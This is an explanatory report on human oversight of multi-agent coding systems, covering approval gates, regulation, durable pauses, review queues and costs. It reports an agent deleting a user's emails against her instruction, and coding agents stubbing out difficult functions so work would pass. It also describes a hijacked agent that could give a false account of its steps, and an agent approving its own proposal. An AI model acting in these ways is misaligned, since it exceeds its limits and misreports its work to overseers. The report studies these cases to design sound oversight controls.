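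Developers can get some of the benefit without relying on an agent to detect its own uncertainty. A list of controls from the company LatticeFlow AI includes prompting the agent to summarize its understanding of the task and request clarification before it proceeds. If the invoicing agent had written "I will search the code folder for the library's name", a person or a critic could have noticed that the plan left out the configuration files, even though the agent had no doubts. With 48 subagents, the engineer wouldn't want to read every summary, but a program could compare them and show her the ones that differ.

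### An instruction that nothing enforced

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails without her approval. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw shortened the conversation to save space, and by her account this removed the instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

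Yue's instruction was clear, and the agent had followed it before. The instruction failed because the agent could delete emails all along, and only a sentence in its context stopped it from doing so. A gate in the mail software would have blocked the deletions whatever the agent remembered. Yue's account describes a single run, but Zhong and colleagues collected dozens of reports of lost or ignored instructions.

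The stop control failed as well. GitLab advises teams to decide, before a boundary fails, who gets notified, how to pause the agent's access, and how to tighten the boundary before work resumes. Yue could not pause the agent's access from where she was. For the library task, the engineer should be able to revoke the committer's credentials from her phone, and the firm should test this before the run starts.

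### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse outputs, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

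High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the library task would probably fall outside these duties. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules specific to them.

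Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance, although Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework* calls human oversight a "mandatory element" of it. Under the framework, organizations should divide responsibility clearly among everyone involved in deploying an agent and keep human oversight effective over time. An organization remains responsible even when its agent acts autonomously.

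Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has worked with financial firms on a more detailed design for agents that make payments, place trades or approve credit. MAS published the design, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. It places a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

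According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority, applies the institution's controls and risk limits, and then chooses one of four outcomes: carry out the action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, Boksic (2026) lists five factors behind the choice: whether the action can be reversed, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. His company sells software for monitoring the requests that programs send one another, so he has a commercial interest in how firms interpret the framework.

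Institutions can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce a record before each action or by using a gateway that intercepts its outgoing requests. The gateway protects better against a forgotten instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent declaring what it is about to do. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper describes a related weakness, that a hijacked agent could submit a false but consistent account of its steps.

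MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, set supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), institutions should meet the sections on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027 and the remaining sections by 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that human oversight is in the later group. Controls should be proportionate to the risk, which leaves each institution to decide which actions need human oversight.

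The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has already said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls, in a speech reported in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (The Straits Times). He also announced a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank learn whom an agent represents, what authority it has and what limits apply. A payment agent several levels down a task tree would need to pass along the same information. Otherwise, the bank could verify the agent without knowing whether its customer had agreed to the payment.

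## What review costs in engineering, waiting and labour

If the invoicing agent submits a proposal on a Friday evening, the engineer may not read it until Monday. Until then, the harness has to preserve the agent's work, and agents that depend on the decision may have to stop. Reviewing the proposal then takes up part of her morning. Fewer requests don't always reduce these burdens, since 40 proposals can take longer to review than 1,200 quick prompts.

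### Pauses that last for days

A program that waits in a computer's memory loses its place if the computer restarts, which can easily happen over a weekend. A durable pause avoids this by having the harness write the run's state to a database, shut the agent down, and restart it when an answer arrives. The saved state must include the agent's context, the proposal, the point the task had reached, and the private copy of the code.

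Developers can buy much of this. Temporal, which makes software for running long processes, documents an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely for approval without using computing power. Its timers survive interruptions, so a deadline still takes effect after a crash.

Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* lists ways approvals can fail. A request gets buried in an inbox, the approver is away, a restart wipes out the state, or a deadline passes without anyone noticing. A firm that fixes these problems one at a time ends up maintaining a database, a scheduler, a notification service and code to reconcile them. Temporal sells a product that handles these problems, but its list is useful for checking any design.

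In a task tree, many agents can pause at once. In LangGraph, a library for building agents, parallel branches can each pause with a separate question. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, shows how an application can resume them together by matching each answer to its pause's identifier. With 40 agents waiting, a mix-up could send the payroll agent an approval meant for invoicing. The review screen should return each answer with both the pause's identifier and the proposal's fingerprint.

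### A step that runs twice

Resuming a run can repeat work that came before the pause. In this simplified example, the invoicing agent orders a test server, drafts a change and waits for an answer:

```
function invoicing_step():
    server = order_test_server()
    draft  = ask_model("Draft the change, using this server", server)
    answer = pause_for_answer(draft)      # may take days
    if answer == "approve":
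        send_to_committer(draft)
```

When the engineer approves the draft, LangGraph reruns the step from the beginning rather than from the line with the pause, according to LangChain, and this time the pause returns her answer. The agent therefore orders a second server. It also gets a second draft from the model and sends that one to the committer. If the second draft differs from the first and nothing checks the proposal's fingerprint, the engineer's approval would apply to a change she never saw.

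In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes how LangGraph repeats the work before a pause when a run resumes. The team wanted that work to run exactly once so that a person could verify it. Guaranteeing this would mean splitting each step in two and putting the pause in the second part. The team found an internal marker that shows when a run is resuming, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a failed step.

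Even when steps are split, a crash can occur halfway through one, so the operations need to be idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. "Set the library to version 5" is idempotent, but "order a server" is not. A developer can make the order idempotent by attaching a key, such as "run 12, invoicing, test server". If the supplier has already received that key, it returns the existing server instead of creating another.

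The committer needs this protection most. Suppose it emails customers about planned downtime and crashes before recording that it did so. After restarting, it finds an approved email and no result. If it tries again, customers may get two emails, and if it doesn't, they may get none. Retrying with the same key is safe if the mail service keeps a record of keys. Otherwise, the firm has to decide beforehand which mistake it would rather risk. A second email is a nuisance, but a second payment could be expensive, so the committer should ask a person before repeating one.

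### What can change during the wait

The firm may release a new version of the harness while a run is paused. The saved state might then refer to a step that no longer exists or lack a field that the new version requires. The firm can keep the old version available until its last paused run finishes, or write code to convert the saved states. Longer waits make this harder. If the firm updates the harness weekly and lets proposals wait for a month, it may have to support four or five versions at once.

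The model may also change. If the provider has withdrawn the old one, a different model has to continue from a context it didn't write. This affects per-action approval more than proposals. A paused action needs its agent to return and finish the task, while an approved proposal needs only the committer, which has no language model. The agent returns only if the engineer rejects the proposal or the proposal lapses.

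Credentials can also expire during the wait. The harness should issue new ones when a run resumes, and check that the person who started the run is still allowed to start it.

A short expiry time limits all these problems but can create extra work. If proposals expire after 24 hours, all 40 that the agents submit on Friday evening will have expired by Monday morning, and the agents will have to check or redraft them. Counting only working hours would avoid this, though the files might still change over the weekend.

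### The review screen, access rights and traces

Cloudflare's sample code shows how much the developer of a review screen still has to add. The code lists pending expense claims, with a description of each, who requested it and when, but it sets every amount to zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from the claim. If the developer missed the comment, reviewers would see every claim listed as $0. In the proposal design, the developer has to connect nine fields to the right data.

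The sample function that approves a claim accepts the approver's name from whatever program calls it. A real system has to take the name from a verified login, because otherwise an agent that could call the function could approve its own proposal in the engineer's name. The firm also has to decide who may approve changes to each service and who stands in when those people are on holiday.

Traces take little space. If each of the library task's 1,200 actions adds 20 kilobytes of results, the trace comes to 24 megabytes. Saving the agent's full context at every action, at perhaps 400 kilobytes each, would bring it to 480 megabytes. Protecting the contents takes more effort, because the trace may contain passwords and customers' invoices. The firm has to remove secrets, restrict who can read the rest, and decide how long to keep it. If it deletes the trace after a month, nobody can use it to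 investigate a fault that appears at the end of the quarter.

### How long a proposal waits

Suppose a reviewer can handle μ proposals an hour and λ arrive each hour. In the simplest queueing model, proposals arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. The average time from a proposal's arrival to its decision is then

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The table applies this to a reviewer who can handle 10 an hour.

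| Proposals arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

The wait grows quickly near the limit because a reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear a cluster of arrivals. At 10 an hour, the queue never settles to a steady average. The waiting times are long-run averages, and at 9.5 an hour a queue that starts empty would take weeks of working time to approach the two-hour average.

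Rejected proposals add to the reviewer's load because most of them are resubmitted. If 8 new proposals arrive each hour and she rejects a quarter of everything she reads, she has to do 8 / 0.75 = 10.7 reviews an hour. She can do only 10, which would be enough for the new proposals alone, but with resubmissions the queue grows without limit. Validation returns defective proposals before they reach her, so it saves waiting time as well as reading time.

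### Forty proposals at once

The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently, but a task tree often produces them in a burst. If 40 proposals arrive together and each takes 6 minutes to review, the reviewer needs 4 hours to clear them. The average proposal waits 6 × (40 + 1) / 2 = 123 minutes for its decision. If the same 40 were spread over an eight-hour day, they would arrive at 5 an hour, and the formula would predict an average wait of 12 minutes. If the burst arrives at 3 p.m. and the reviewer leaves at 5, half the proposals wait until the next morning.

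A second reviewer would halve the time to clear the burst. The order of review matters too. If the payroll agent can't finish until someone decides on invoicing, the engineer should read the invoicing proposal first. The harness can use the dependencies listed in each proposal to identify which proposals block the most other work.

Merging can delay the start of review. If 39 agents finish within an hour and the payroll agent takes five, the complete package isn't ready for five hours. The engineer can start on the first 39 reports, but she may then approve something that conflicts with the payroll report. It seems sensible to let her start early on changes she can easily undo and hold back the deletion until every report is in.

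When a change has to pass several approval gates one after another, the delays add up. Suppose the engineer, the service's owner and a security reviewer take an average of 2, 3 and 4 hours to respond. A change then waits 9 hours on average, longer than a working day, even if each person spends only a few minutes reading it. They could all review it at the same time, but if one of them rejected it, the others might have to read the revised version.

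### When review couldn't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study analyzed 196,212 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

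The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

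Full review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first code to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company had labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

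The reduction in human review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that had to be reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with fixes once the researchers accounted for their greater overall activity. These measures would miss gradual damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. Human review seems likely to decline at other firms too, because agents can multiply proposals much faster than a firm can train reviewers.

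Automated approval of individual actions can increase this pressure. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use Claude Code's auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, because developers chose whether to use it, and productive developers may be more likely to adopt new tools. In He and colleagues' study, early adopters of AI tools were far more productive than their colleagues even before adopting them. If auto mode did cause the increase, a reviewer who received 8 proposals an hour would now receive 10, the most she can handle. Two of the customers Anthropic describes, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, still have people review the finished pull requests.

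### Hours of reading in the library task

The table compares the engineer's workload under four designs, leaving aside the final deletion. The times per item are assumptions.

| What she reviews | Calculation | Time | What she leaves unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,200 × 10 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | Earlier steps and the reasons for each action |
| One proposal per service | 40 × 6 minutes | 4 hours | Searches and abandoned drafts, beyond the evidence attached |
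| One merged proposal per team | 8 × 15 minutes | 2 hours | Much of the detail about each service |
| One plan and 8 sampled proposals | 20 minutes + 8 × 6 minutes | 68 minutes | The other 32 proposals |

Individual prompts take less time than proposals here only because each prompt gets just 10 seconds. Yan's participants spent about that long and approved many actions they should have refused. At 12 seconds per prompt the two designs take equally long, and careful reading could bring the total for prompts to 11 hours. Proposals save time when the engineer needs context to judge a change, because she reads that context once per service instead of once per action.

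With merged proposals, she has 3 minutes per service. That may be enough if four of a team's five services need the same change, since the merge program can group those four and leave her free to examine the fifth. If all five changes differ, she has half as much time for each as she would with separate proposals.

Reading a plan and a sample saves the most time, but a sample of 8 is weak evidence. Even if 11 of the 40 proposals were faulty, a random sample of 8 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for when a firm can stop reviewing a kind of task. If the firm is willing to skip review when the error rate is below q, it first needs about 3/q audits in a row without an error. If the true rate were exactly q, that many clean audits would occur only about 5% of the time. When q is 5%, the rule requires 60 audits, which is more than the number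 of services in the library task.

The firm could collect 60 audits over eight similar runs if the model and the kind of work stayed the same. But an audit counts only if the reviewer would have noticed an error. The engineer could instead read the eight riskiest proposals, which would probably prevent more harm than reading a random eight but reveal less about the other 32.

An experiment in the same paper shows that understating the drafter's error rate can lead to too little checking. When the instructions gave the rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time. Giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The experiment counted each of these errors as 600 minutes lost, which averages 135 minutes per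 draft. These minutes are based on the experiment's assumptions, not on timing people at work.

### What agents, critics and reviewers cost

Human review can cost more than running the agents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service AI agent, and tokens at 20–25%. If oversight is 72% of the variable cost and tokens are 23%, halving oversight saves 36% of that cost, while halving the token bill saves about 12%. When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10–20% of runs. It recommends reducing the number of exceptions and simplifying review rather than concentrating on cheaper models.

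McKinsey bases its estimates on its own analysis and client work, and doesn't publish the underlying data. The shares exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agents. McKinsey also notes that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code, so the banking figures don't apply directly to the library task.

McKinsey puts the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which allows a rough cost estimate for the library task. An agent normally sends its whole context to the model at every step, so 30 steps with a context of about 33,000 tokens use a million input tokens. If each agent also writes 20,000 tokens, it costs $5.60, and all 49 cost $274. If two critics examine each of the 40 proposals, and each critic reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, they add $52. Four hours of the engineer's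 time at $100 an hour cost $400.

On these assumptions, critics are cheap compared with the engineer. At McKinsey's price for an older lightweight model, all 80 reviews would cost about $2, though a weaker critic might miss more. Having three agents draft each service's change independently would be much more expensive, because the 80 extra drafting agents would cost $448, excluding the cost of comparing their results.

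Spending can still grow quickly. EY, another consultancy, gives the example of a customer-service chat that used to cost $0.04 and may now cost $1.20 when it involves searching for information, planning and subagents. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By the study's figures, spending per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. Part of the rise came from developers switching from another tool, whose costs the figures omit.

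### A million lines and one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how one person oversaw many agents. Sumner used Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a Claude model it had not yet released.

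In the main workflows, one agent wrote or repaired code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections, so half the roles were for review. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them found code that would free the same memory twice, a fault the compiler had accepted.

The translation added just over a million lines. Reading them at an assumed 500 lines an hour would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work. Sumner compared many of the lines with the originals, but mostly he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the translation rules. He had developed those rules with Claude in about three hours and tried the process on three files before using it on all 1,448. When agents began replacing difficult functions with empty ones, he changed the instructions instead of correcting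 each case himself.

He also had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked for both languages. Every test had to pass before he merged the new code, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the initial writing at about two days. Most of the remaining time went into getting the code to compile and pass the tests.

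The work before the merge used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens, which the provider charged less for, and 690 million output tokens. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at standard prices, or about $24 for each of the 6,778 commits. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the work by hand. Nobody tested that estimate, and few projects have a test suite as thorough as this one's.

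Nineteen known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, so they were hard to spot by comparing the two versions. In another case, an agent used a temporary value for a limit and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but no later phase did. The temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. If the agent had listed the temporary value as an unresolved item in a proposal, a program could have blocked the merge until someone dealt with it.

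Some programmers would rather keep changes small enough for a person to read. In *“Doctor, it hurts when agents create unreviewable PRs.” “Don’t do that.”*, Udell describes building a 42,805-line application with agents in small, testable pieces. He reads the code as the agents write it and keeps roughly five to seven tasks open. Others claim that higher output justifies not having people follow the work from end to end. Udell says he can't judge that claim because he doesn't build software at industrial scale. Sumner chose to translate everything at once because doing it in stages would have required temporary code to connect the old and new parts. The library task doesn't have that problem, because the firm can update and release each of the 40 services separately.
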